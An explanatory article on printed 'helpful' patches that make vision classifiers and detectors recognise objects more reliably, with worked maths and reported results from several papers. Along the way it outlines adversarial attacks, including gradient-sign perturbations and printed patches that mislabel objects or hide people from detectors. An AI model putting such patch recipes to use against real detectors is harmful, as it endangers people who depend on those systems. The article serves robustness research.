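# Defensive and angelic patches: adding printed patterns to objects so that vision models recognise them more reliably

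## What are defensive and angelic patches?

Defensive and angelic patches are printed patterns that people attach to objects so that computer vision models recognise those objects more reliably. In a typical case, from *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance* (2023), Si, Li and colleagues added artificial fog to a photograph of three people. An object detector, the kind of program that an autonomous car uses to locate people and vehicles, missed one of the three. When each person carried a small patch, the same detector found all three and drew more accurate boxes around them. Si and colleagues imagine the pattern on a raincoat.

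A helpful patch is a pattern optimised to make a model recognise an object correctly, then added to the object or the area around it. Researchers have called these patterns "unadversarial", "defensive" and "angelic", and the term "helpful patch" covers all three. The optimisation uses the detector itself, and a nearly identical optimisation produces patterns that hide people from detectors.

### What a vision model computes

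A classifier computes a probability for every class it was trained on and labels the whole image with the most probable one. A detector outputs a box, a label and a confidence for each object it finds. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) attacked YOLOv2, a detector that lays a grid over the image and proposes five candidate boxes per cell. Each box has a position, a size, a score for whether it contains an object, and a score for each class. The software then drops boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold, so the detector misses a pedestrian when no box around that person scores high enough.

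The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. A detector's loss is the sum of two parts, one that grows as the predicted box moves away from the true box and one that grows as confidence in the correct class falls.

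The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would change if any one of the numbers it depends on rose slightly. During training, engineers compute the gradient with respect to the model's weights, its millions of internal parameters, and move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss also depends on the image's pixels, so backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients by working backwards through the network, can continue past the first layer to the image itself. It then gives one value per pixel and colour channel, whose sign shows whether brightening that spot would raise or lower the loss. Engineers can use these values to fit the image to the model, adjusting the pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

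### Adversarial examples and adversarial patches

An attacker can use pixel gradients to make a model fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

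Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $J$ the loss and $\epsilon$ a small step. Every pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

Their explanation is that small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies 150,000 pixel values by weights with an average size of 0.01 and sums the results. Changing each pixel value by only 0.007, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the sum by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or about 10. The same method works equally well for raising the score of the correct class.

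Changing every pixel requires access to the digital image, which an attacker in a street or a warehouse doesn't have. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, confined the change to a sticker and put no limit on how conspicuous it could be. Such an adversarial patch is a pattern optimised to make a model fail or give a label the attacker chooses. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was placed beside the banana, the classifier gave the label "toaster" with 99% confidence. In their digital tests, a picture of a real toaster worked far less well than the optimised pattern, so the effect does not come simply from showing the model a toaster.

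A sticker has to work from wherever the camera happens to be, and ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a slight change of angle. The remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of optimising the pattern for one view, the algorithm optimises its average effect over many random views. Brown and colleagues wrote the version for patches as

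$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes patch $p$ into photograph $x$ at location $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. At each step the algorithm draws a photograph, a position, a scale and a rotation at random, pastes the patch in, computes the gradient back through the pasting to the patch's pixels, and nudges them. A pattern that works only in one position gains little from this, because the next draw will put it somewhere else.

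Athalye and colleagues used the same idea to colour a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, a classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice. They had to include the printer's colour errors and the camera's noise among the random transformations. Robustness to a wider range of transformations, including changes in viewpoint, generally requires a larger and more visible change to the object.

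### Turning the attack round

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, set the two problems side by side. With $\delta$ for the change to the image and $\Delta$ for the set of changes that are allowed, the attack is

$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)$$

and the help is

$$\delta_{unadv} = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y).$$

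A helpful patch uses the same model $f_\theta$, loss $L$ and correct label $y$ as an attack, but minimises the loss instead of maximising it. In the update rule for a patch, the attacker adds $\epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_p L)$ to the pixels and the helper subtracts it. If the attack aims for a chosen label, the sign doesn't need to change. Brown and colleagues' formula raises the probability of whichever label it is given, so replacing "toaster" with the object's true label produces a helpful patch.

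Helpful and adversarial patches share the same mathematics, but helpful ones are harder to make. Si and colleagues point out that an attacker can defeat a detector by making either the box or the label wrong, while a helper has to get both right. A patch that lies on an object also hides part of it. Thys and colleagues, whose patch was a square of about 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body, measured this effect using random noise as a control. Of the people that YOLOv2 found in unaltered test images, it still found 87% when a patch of random noise covered part of each person, and 26% when the optimised patch did. A helpful patch in the same place would have to make up for a loss like the 13% caused by noise before it could improve detection.

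### The terms researchers use to measure the effect

A corruption is a degradation of the image that nobody designed to fool the model, such as fog, frost, blur or a change of brightness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test set, ImageNet-C, which has 15 simulated types of corruption at five severities each. The paper distinguishes corruption robustness, a model's average accuracy over such degradations, from adversarial robustness, its accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker could find. Helpful patches mostly aim to improve corruption robustness. A patch is corruption-aware if its makers optimised it on images with the same corruption that they later test, such as frost, and corruption-agnostic if they optimised it on clear images and added the corruption only for the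 test.

Testing a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) sets out the usual scheme, under which this predicted box is a true positive if the IoU threshold is 0.5 and a false positive if it is 0.75.

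Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. If ten pedestrians are in view and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. Lowering the confidence threshold usually finds more people but also adds more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off, and *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) defines it as the area under the curve of precision against recall. If an image contains two pedestrians and the detector's three boxes, in order of confidence, are right, wrong and right, precision is 1 when the detector finds the first pedestrian and 2/3 when it finds the second. The average precision is then (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

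On COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, the main figure is average precision averaged again over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Average recall is also averaged over IoU thresholds, and *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) adds that COCO reports it with different limits on the number of boxes per image. These averages are useful for comparing detectors, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cautions that they give relatively little information about how well one particular configuration performs. For example, an average precision of 20% does not mean that the detector finds one pedestrian in five.

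A source model is one whose gradients were used to make the patch, and any other model is unseen. In one test, Brown and colleagues made a patch using four classifiers as source models, then tried it on a fifth, unseen classifier. A patch transfers if it also works on an unseen model.

The no-patch baseline is the same model's performance on the same images without any patch. If a detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians in fog without the patch and 75 with it, the patch has raised the detection rate by 15 percentage points. Comparing two patches with each other can't show whether either one helps, because one may beat the other by a wide margin even if the model does worse with either patch than with none.

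### Who controls the object, and who owns the model

All of this work depends on somebody having partial control over how the object looks. Salman and colleagues remark that a person who could set every pixel of the image might as well write the correct answer into it. In practice, the designer can add a sticker or a coat of paint to the object but does not control the weather, background or camera.

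In the simplest case, the same person owns both the object and the model. Salman and colleagues give the example of a drone operator who trains the drone's landing software and can also repaint the landing pad. Vision models tend to rely on different features from people, so a colour that people see easily, such as bright yellow, may not suit the model. Because the operator has the model, they can use its exact gradients to compute a pattern, then test the pad and model together before the drone flies.

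A pedestrian wearing a patterned raincoat has no control over the detectors in passing cars. Cars from several companies may use the same street, each company with a different detector, and the pedestrian can't alter these models or, usually, compute their gradients. Si and colleagues suggest that someone might reverse-engineer one of them. Otherwise, the pattern has to be made using substitute models and then transfer to the cars' detectors. Road signs pose much the same problem, because a highway authority controls the sign and the carmakers control the software. *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a direction sign that a model misreads as "Turn Right" when it snows.

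Pedestrians already wear clothing designed to make them visible to human eyes. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing a dark test track. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow in any trial where the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, although both slowed in some trials where it wore plain black. The Subaru stopped in time in all but one of its 53 trials. AAA, the American motoring association, also got mixed results at night in its 2025 tests. According to the AASHTO Journal, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

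Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials per condition, and two of their three systems used radar as well as cameras. Neither set of tests used an optimised pattern, but the tests support the premise behind the pedestrian case that an outfit which helps a human driver can fail to help a braking system or even stop it from working.

Three papers developed the idea. Salman and colleagues (2020) optimised stickers and surface textures against an already trained classifier, for people who own both the object and the model. Wang and colleagues (2022) moved the pattern into a frame around the object and made it in two stages using several classifiers, so that it might also work on other models. Si and colleagues (2023) designed patches for detectors instead of classifiers. They placed the patch at the centre of each object and intended it for a wearer who has no control over the detector.

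## How is a patch computed that helps a classifier?

Salman and colleagues start with a trained classifier and keep its weights fixed, changing only the pixels of the patch. Each class has its own patch, so ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, needs 1,000 patches. The tiger patch has to help with any photograph of a tiger, including those the algorithm never used, so it can't depend on the details of one picture.

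Salman and colleagues use the term "fixed-model setting" for leaving the model's weights unchanged. The algorithm still needs the model's gradients, so its basic form suits someone who has a copy of the model.

### Optimising a flat patch

The algorithm starts from a square of random colours, $\theta$. At each iteration it draws a batch of labelled photographs from the training set and keeps the ones that show the patch's class. It also draws a random transformation $T$, which rotates, scales and shifts the patch. A mask $m$, equal to 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, goes through the same transformation and marks the pixels of the photograph that the patch will replace. With $x$ for the photograph, the patched image is

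$$x' = x \cdot (1 - T(m)) + T(\theta) \cdot T(m).$$

Where the transformed mask is 1, the first term is zero and the image shows the patch. Where the mask is 0, the second term is zero and the photograph is unchanged.

Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss on the patched image back through the classifier and through the pasting to the patch. Rotating or scaling an image only mixes neighbouring pixel values, so the software can work out how much each patch pixel contributed to each pixel of the patched image. The last operation moves every patch pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss:

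$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\theta \, \ell_w(x', y))$$

Here $\ell_w$ is the loss of a classifier with weights $w$, $y$ is the correct label and $\eta$ is the step size. The random transformations serve the same purpose as in Athalye and colleagues' expectation over transformation.

Salman and colleagues used batches of 512 photographs and went through the training set 30 times, although the patches settled within the first ten passes. Step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave very similar results. They varied the photographs only in the ways that are routine when training a classifier and did not add simulated fog, blur or noise, so these patches are corruption-agnostic.

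The patch's random position can be anywhere in the photograph. Salman and colleagues would rather have pasted the patch onto the object, but most classification datasets have labels without bounding boxes, so the object's location is unknown. A tiger patch may land on the tiger's flank, over its face or on the grass behind it. The tests on photographs therefore measure the effect of a pattern anywhere in the same picture as the object. A sticker on a real object is a narrower case, since it always hides part of the object.

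### A worked example with four pixels

A very small linear model shows why a patch can help in conditions that its makers never simulated, and also why it can go wrong. The image has four grey pixels, two on the object ($x_1$, $x_2$) and two where the patch will go ($p_1$, $p_2$). Values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, with mid-grey at 0. The classifier computes

$$s = x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.8p_1 - 0.6p_2 - 0.2$$

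and accepts the object as a member of the right class if the score $s$ is positive.

Suppose the object's pixels are (0.1, −0.3) and the patch area is plain mid-grey. The score is 0.1 + 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.05, so the classifier only just accepts the object. A haze then halves the contrast, moving every pixel halfway towards mid-grey. The object's pixels become (0.05, −0.15) and the score falls to 0.05 + 0.075 − 0.2 = −0.075. The classifier now rejects the object, because the haze has halved the object's contribution to the score but left the offset of −0.2 unchanged.

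To find a helpful patch, the algorithm minimises a loss that falls as the score rises. Brightening $p_1$ raises the score and brightening $p_2$ lowers it, so the gradient of the loss is negative at $p_1$ and positive at $p_2$. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the sign of the gradient, which makes $p_1$ brighter and $p_2$ darker. From a mid-grey start, the patch goes to (0.1, −0.1), then (0.2, −0.2), and each step adds 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.14 to the score. After five steps, the patch reaches the limits of the scale at (0.5, −0.5), where $p_1$ is white and $p_2$ is black, and the score has risen by 0.7.

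With this patch the object scores 0.75 instead of 0.05. In the haze the patch fades too, to (0.25, −0.25), and adds only 0.35. The score is then 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.275, and the classifier still accepts the object. The patch was optimised without any haze, but it gives the score a margin larger than the amount the haze takes away.

The patch adds 0.7 to the score of any object it is attached to. A blank object, with both pixels at mid-grey, scores −0.2 without the patch and 0.5 with it. An object of another class, with pixels (−0.3, 0.2), scores −0.6 without the patch and 0.1 with it. With the patch, the classifier wrongly accepts both objects.

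| Object | Score without patch | Score with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Right class, normal contrast | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Right class, contrast halved | −0.075 | 0.275 |
| Blank object | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Another class | −0.6 | 0.1 |

A fainter patch would have avoided both mistakes. At (0.13, −0.13), it would add 0.182 in clear conditions, leaving the blank object just below zero at −0.018. In the haze it would add 0.091, lifting the right object just above zero to 0.016. The optimisation makes the patch stronger than this because it computes the loss only for objects of the right class, and for those a stronger patch always lowers the loss.

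### How much of the answer is in the patch?

With the full-strength patch, the example object gets 0.7 of its score from the patch and 0.25 from its own pixels. Someone who could set every pixel of the image could, in Salman and colleagues' words, "just directly encode the ground-truth label". In *Amicable Aid*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) tried this by adjusting whole images in 100 small steps to reduce the classifier's loss. The accuracy of VGG16, a standard classifier, on ImageNet rose from 71.59% to 100% with changes too slight to see. With changes so large that people could no longer recognise the pictures, accuracy was still 77.59%.

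Those figures are little evidence of how well VGG16 recognises objects, because the computation starts from the correct label. Salman and colleagues' own tests on photographs have a milder form of this problem, because they chose the patch for each photograph by its correct label. A photograph of a tiger, for example, always received the tiger patch. A drone operator can legitimately do the same, since the operator knows which object is the landing pad. But a rise in accuracy could then mean either that the classifier recognises the object better or that it gets the label from the patch alone.

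Salman and colleagues tested what happens when an image carries a patch made for a different class, using a ResNet-50 classifier and CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. Accuracy was 98.93% when the patch matched the image's class. When it didn't match, the classifier predicted the image's class 60.3% of the time on average, the patch's class 31.2% of the time, and another class the remaining 8.5%.

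The classifier therefore still uses the image, as Salman and colleagues conclude. But for almost a third of the images its answer followed the wrong patch, which is the same mistake as the second false acceptance in the worked example. An adversarial patch would dominate more often, and Salman and colleagues trace the difference to the training images. An attacker optimises the pattern over photographs of every kind, so it comes to override whatever else is in view. A helpful patch is optimised only over photographs of its own class, so the optimisation does not favour patterns that override other classes.

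Designing one patch for a whole class is also harder than adjusting a single image. Kim and colleagues explain this by describing how a classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each class. A single fixed change that helps many images has to leave every image inside its own correct region, whereas one that attacks them only has to push each image out of its correct region, in almost any direction. Salman and colleagues' patches face an easier version of this problem, because all the images that share a patch belong in the same region.

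### Results on ordinary and corrupted photographs

Salman and colleagues tested patches on ImageNet that covered 1%, 5%, 20% and 45% of the image. Accuracy rose with every increase in size. The 5% patch, about 50 by 50 pixels on the usual 224 by 224 photograph, raised accuracy on clean photographs by 26.3%.

That number is ambiguous. Salman and colleagues name ResNet-50 as the classifier in their main text, but Kim and colleagues measured an ordinary ResNet-50 at 76.15% on ImageNet, so a gain of 26.3 percentage points would take it past 100%. Salman and colleagues label the detailed ImageNet charts in their appendix ResNet-18, a smaller network whose usual accuracy is about 70%, where that gain is possible. If the figure is instead a relative gain for ResNet-50, its accuracy rises from 76% to about 96%, roughly the same result as for ResNet-18. On either reading, a small patch removed most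 of the classifier's errors on clean photographs.

The gain was larger on corrupted photographs, where the classifier made more errors without a patch. A patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Salman and colleagues pasted the patch before applying the corruption, so that fog or blur degraded the patch too. The standard version of ImageNet-C contains only images that are already corrupted, so they rewrote all 15 corruptions as software and checked that models scored within 1% of their accuracy on the standard files.

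Neither the classifier nor the patches had been trained on these corruptions, so the result supports what the worked example suggests, which is that a patch that adds a large margin in clear conditions keeps part of it when the picture gets worse. However, the test covered only patches that software inserted into photographs, with the correct label known in advance.

A printed code could also carry the label, so Salman and colleagues compared their patches with QR codes. They made one code for each ImageNet class, pasted the right code onto each photograph, applied the same corruptions and ran a standard QR reader. The codes did much worse than the patches. A QR reader also can't identify an object if it can't read the code, whereas Salman and colleagues point out that a classifier can still recognise an object whose patch is hidden or missing.

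Salman and colleagues also fixed a pattern of random noise for each class and trained a new classifier on photographs that carried those patterns, so the model adapted to the patches rather than the reverse. On every corruption, these classifiers did worse than an unchanged classifier with optimised patches. This is evidence that the design of the pattern matters, since the noise patches marked the classes just as consistently and the classifier had the chance to learn them.

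In the closest comparison, Salman and colleagues replaced the optimised patch with a reduced copy of a real photograph. For each class, they used the training photograph on which the classifier's loss was lowest, in effect the most typical example for that classifier. This tests whether an optimised patch helps more than a small picture of the right object. A randomly chosen training photograph did worse than the lowest-loss one. Salman and colleagues show the results for the lowest-loss photograph in charts but don't give a figure for the optimised patch's advantage over it.

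### Covering a three-dimensional object

A flat sticker goes out of view when the object turns round, so for objects that may be viewed from any side, Salman and colleagues optimised a pattern that covers the whole surface. This version needs a mesh, which is a digital model of the object's shape, and a set of background pictures, but no photographs of the object. The pattern is a texture, a flat image of 200 by 200 pixels that graphics software wraps around the mesh.

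At each iteration the algorithm picks a random position and orientation for the object. A renderer, which is a program that computes a picture from shapes, surfaces and light, then draws the object with the current texture over a random background. The classifier labels the picture, and the algorithm uses the sign of the loss gradient to adjust the texture's pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, as in the flat version. However, a renderer usually doesn't provide the derivative of the picture with respect to the texture, so backpropagation can't compute the gradient this update needs.

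Athalye and colleagues had already dealt with this problem for their 3D-printed turtle. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, they treat every pixel of the rendered picture as a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. If $x$ now stands for the texture, the whole picture is

$$Mx + b$$

where the matrix $M$ records which texture pixels appear where, and $b$ is the background. The gradient of this expression is easy to compute. When the object turns, different parts of the texture come into view, so the algorithm has to work out $M$ and $b$ again for every new pose.

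Salman and colleagues find where each texture pixel appears by rendering the object a second time, in the same pose, with a texture whose colours are coordinates. The pixel in row 40 and column 65 of this texture has the colour (40, 65, 0), so any point with that colour in the second picture shows row 40, column 65 of the real texture. The software can then build a crude picture of the object by copying the colour of each pixel in the real texture to the points where that pixel appears, and filling the rest with the background.

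The crude picture has simple gradients but lacks shading, and the proper rendering has shading but no gradients. The algorithm combines them:

$$x_{unadv} = x_{crude} - \text{stop}(x_{crude}) + x_{render}$$

The function "stop" leaves a value unchanged, so the two crude terms cancel and the classifier receives the proper rendering. Because backpropagation treats the output of "stop" as a constant, only the first term affects the gradients, and the software uses the gradients of the crude picture.

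These gradients are approximate because they ignore lighting and how the surface distorts the texture. Suppose a shadow halves the brightness of one part of the object. The true gradient there is half of what the algorithm computes, but it has the same sign, and the update uses only the sign. The approximation can still give the wrong sign when one texture pixel affects several points in the image and their gradients have opposite signs.

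*Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers* (Pestana, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that optimising patches through a renderer is worth the extra work. It tested patches on five digital objects in three views each. The classifier was right in 7 of the 15 views without a patch, and in the same 7 with patches optimised on flat photographs. It was right in all 15 with patches optimised through a renderer, but those patches had been made using the same five objects.

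### Simulated weather and a landing drone

Salman and colleagues made textures for a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck, then placed the objects in a city inside AirSim, Microsoft's simulator for drones and other vehicles. They put each object in five locations and photographed it from 1,000 camera positions around each location. The two weather conditions were fog and one described as snow in the main text but dust in the appendix. The simulator drew the weather as part of the scene, which is more realistic than laying fog over a finished photograph.

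Salman and colleagues used ResNet-50 to make the textures and ResNet-18 to test them, so the tests required some transfer to a model not used to make them. Charts in their post for Microsoft Research show that the classifier did better on the optimised warplane, bus and truck than on the ordinary versions at every severity of fog and dust. The container ship is an exception to their claim of consistent improvement. In mild fog and dust, the classifier did slightly better on the ordinary ship, and it did better on the optimised one only as conditions worsened.

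Because visibility in the warplane simulator was poor, Salman and colleagues also tested a jet with a lighter, whiter surface as a control. The classifier did worse on it than on the ordinary dark jet, although a human designer might expect the lighter one to show up better. So the optimised pattern did not help simply by making the aircraft brighter.

For the landing test, they replaced the classifier with a model that estimates the landing pad's position. They swapped the final layer of ResNet-18 for one that outputs the pad's distance in two horizontal directions, and trained the model on simulated aerial images. They then optimised the pad's surface in much the same way as the other textures, with the squared error of the position estimate as the loss. In flight, a controller used the estimates to steer the drone until it was above the pad.

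Salman and colleagues optimised the pad for the same model that the drone used, which favoured the patch. They report in the post that in clear air the drone landed correctly every time on both the standard pad and the optimised one. In fog it still landed correctly every time on the optimised pad, but only 60% of the time on the standard one. In denser fog it failed to land correctly on the standard pad and succeeded more than 70% of the time on the optimised one.

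## What do defensive patches add?

Salman and colleagues optimised each patch for a single classifier and pasted it at a random position, where it could cover part of the object. Wang and colleagues saw two further weaknesses in earlier methods of this kind. The methods helped against only some kinds of noise, a term that covers both corruptions and deliberate attacks. They could also fail to help a different classifier, or even make it worse.

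Wang and colleagues' defensive patch is a frame around the object. An algorithm first optimises the frame with no object in the picture, so that a classifier assigns the frame to the object's class. It then adapts the frame to real photographs and to several classifiers at once.

### A frame instead of a sticker

The frame resembles the border of a road sign. The software pastes it in as Salman and colleagues do, but without randomly rotating, scaling or shifting it. Wang and colleagues write the framed image as $x \oplus \delta$, where $x$ is the photograph and $\delta$ is the patch. The frame takes up about one fifth of the image, which makes it roughly two pixels wide on the 32 by 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10.

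Because the frame hides none of the object, it avoids the loss of detections that Thys and colleagues measured with patches of random noise. However, the frame needs a printable border around the object, which a highway authority can add to a sign but a pedestrian does not have.

Wang and colleagues define a defensive patch by the condition

$$F(x) = F(x' \oplus \delta)$$

where $F$ is the classifier and $x'$ is the photograph after noise has degraded it. The classifier must give the degraded photograph with a frame the same label as the clear photograph without one. Read literally, the formula puts a clean frame on a picture that is already degraded, whereas Salman and colleagues pasted their patches first and then corrupted the whole image. Real snow falls on the sign and the frame alike.

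The paper's main text does not say which order the digital tests followed, and the order could change the results. In the four-pixel example, the haze faded both the patch and the object, and the score was 0.275. If the haze had left the patch untouched, the score would have been 0.625.

### Stage one: a frame with no object in it

Stage one starts from a picture whose frame pixels are all 1 and whose other pixels are all 0, which is a white border around a black square. Each class has its own copy. A trained classifier labels this picture, and the algorithm adjusts the frame to lower the loss

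$$L_p = -\log P_M(\delta_0^k)$$

Here $\delta_0^k$ is the frame for class $k$, and $P_M$ is the probability that the classifier $M$ gives to that class. For $M$, Wang and colleagues used VGG-19, a deeper relative of the VGG-16 classifier in their tests. Stage one uses no photographs, so if it succeeds with the class "ship", VGG-19 labels an empty frame "ship".

Wang and colleagues call $L_p$ an entropy-based loss, but it is the negative log-probability of one class, the usual loss for a classifier. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over all the classes, whichever of them is correct:

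$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Suppose the target class is "ship", but VGG-19 gives the frame a probability of 0.99 for "cat" and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine classes. The entropy is about 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 2.3 for ten classes. An algorithm that minimised entropy could barely reduce it further, even though VGG-19 recognises the frame as the wrong class. $L_p$ is 6.8, because the probability of "ship" is only about 0.001, so the algorithm that minimises $L_p$ keeps changing the frame.

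Some of the same researchers had already used a two-stage design for an attack. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, made adversarial patches for a classifier of supermarket products. They first combined textures from photographs that were hard for the classifier, using a loss that pushed the classifier's probabilities towards an even spread. They then optimised the patch from that starting point. This patch cut the classifier's accuracy to 5.42%, while patches that started from a white square cut it only to 17.67% and those that started from random noise only to 18.96%.

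The attack starts from a pattern that leaves the classifier unsure, while the defensive patch starts from one that makes it confident in the right answer. Liu and colleagues' figures support the general idea of choosing the starting point carefully. Gradient steps lead to a solution near where they begin, so two runs with the same final loss can produce patches of very different strength.

Stage one also optimises directly for the side effect in the four-pixel example, where the patch made the classifier accept a blank object. Salman and colleagues' classifier sometimes gave an object the label of a mismatched patch, even though they had optimised every patch together with photographs of its class. A defensive patch may well bias the classifier more strongly, because it begins as a frame that a classifier can label without any object.

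### Stage two: one frame for four classifiers

Wang and colleagues used VGG-16, ResNet-50, ShuffleNet-V2 and MobileNet-V3 as source models in stage two. The last two are small networks designed for phones and other devices with little computing power.

For each classifier $F_i$, the algorithm makes a copy of the current frame, $\hat{\delta}_i$, which Wang and colleagues call an intermediate patch. It places the copy around clear photographs of class $k$ and adjusts it to raise

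$$L_t = y^k \cdot \log P_{F_i}(x \oplus \hat{\delta}_i)$$

where $y^k$ stands for the correct label. $L_t$ is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label, so raising it amounts to lowering the loss that Salman and colleagues used. Because the photographs are clear, the defensive patch is corruption-agnostic.

The algorithm now has four frames, each suited to one classifier, and has to merge them. Wang and colleagues argue that different classifiers rely on similar relations between distant parts of an image, so they designed a loss to preserve those relations. It compares the Gram matrix $G$ of the image with the final frame $\delta$ to the Gram matrix of the same image with each intermediate patch:

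$$L_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert G(x \oplus \delta) - G(x \oplus \hat{\delta}_i) \rVert_2^2$$

$N$ is the number of source models, here four.

A Gram matrix is a table of products between pairs of items, which in Wang and colleagues' formula are pixels. To fill in row $p$ and column $q$, the software multiplies the red values of pixels $p$ and $q$, does the same for green and blue, and adds the three products.

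For example, take a picture with only two pixels. The first belongs to the object and is pure red, with the colour values (1, 0, 0). The second belongs to the frame, and an intermediate patch makes it dark yellow, (0.5, 0.5, 0). The Gram matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1 is the red pixel multiplied by itself. The 0.5 beside it is the product of the red pixel and the yellow one, and the 0.5 in the bottom right corner is the yellow pixel multiplied by itself. If the final frame makes the second pixel teal, (0, 0.5, 0.5), the matrix becomes

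$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two entries differ by 0.5, so the sum of the squared differences is 0.5. The algorithm can lower this sum by adding red to the frame pixel. Making the pixel purple, (0.5, 0, 0.5), would bring the sum to zero, because purple and dark yellow have the same product with red. Here, the loss preserves the relation between the frame and the object without requiring the same colour.

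A real photograph leaves much less freedom. If the object also has a green pixel, its product with dark yellow is 0.5 and its product with purple is 0, so purple no longer matches. Once the object contains enough different colours, the final frame can match an intermediate patch's matrix only by copying its pixels. For the entries that pair a frame pixel with an object pixel, the best compromise between four intermediate patches is their pixel-by-pixel average. The best compromise differs from this average only for the entries that pair frame pixels with each other.

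The formula printed in Wang and colleagues' paper uses pixel values and is closer to averaging than their description suggests. Liu and colleagues computed their Gram matrices from values inside the network, which is the usual way to capture texture, and Wang and colleagues' software may do the same.

After the algorithm lowers $L_c$, it starts a new set of intermediate patches from the final frame. Wang and colleagues ran this process for up to 20 rounds.

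### Results with four classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested the frames on CIFAR-10 with 16 kinds of simulated corruption, each at five intensities. They also tested the frames against two attacks: an adversarial laser beam, which misleads a classifier with a line of light, and an adversarial patch of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy without a defensive patch, then with one.

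| Images | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNet-V2 | MobileNet-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 92.67 → 99.27 | 94.65 → 98.82 | 93.65 → 99.02 | 92.33 → 99.68 |
| Corruptions | 54.67 → 91.02 | 51.51 → 76.04 | 52.04 → 83.26 | 49.71 → 87.37 |
| Laser beam | 80.40 → 97.27 | 85.65 → 96.04 | 78.90 → 96.07 | 84.13 → 98.67 |
| Adversarial patch | 19.99 → 40.83 | 53.51 → 70.81 | 43.76 → 67.67 | 46.76 → 64.82 |

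Accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons. The largest gains were on corrupted images, ranging from 24.5 percentage points for ResNet to 37.7 for MobileNet. The frames were less successful against adversarial patches, where VGG's accuracy doubled but it still misclassified about 59% of the images.

The four test models are the same classifiers that supplied the gradients in stage two. The results therefore show that one frame can work for four known models, which is useful to a company that runs several classifiers of its own, but they don't show that the frame works for unseen models. Si and colleagues later presented their patch as the first physical defence to work on several unseen models.

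As in Salman and colleagues' tests, each photograph received the frame for its own class, so part of the gain may come from the frame indicating the correct label.

Wang and colleagues report two of the no-patch baselines inconsistently. The table above uses their four-model results, which give ShuffleNet 93.65% on clear images and 52.04% on corrupted ones, and MobileNet 92.33% and 49.71%. Their table of single-model results swaps these two pairs. The swap changes each network's gain on corrupted images by about 2.3 points but does not affect the averages over all four classifiers.

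### The headline margins

Wang and colleagues summarise the four-model results as average improvements of 31.10 percentage points on corruptions and 20.18 on adversarial noise. These are average margins over two rival defences, not over an undefended classifier.

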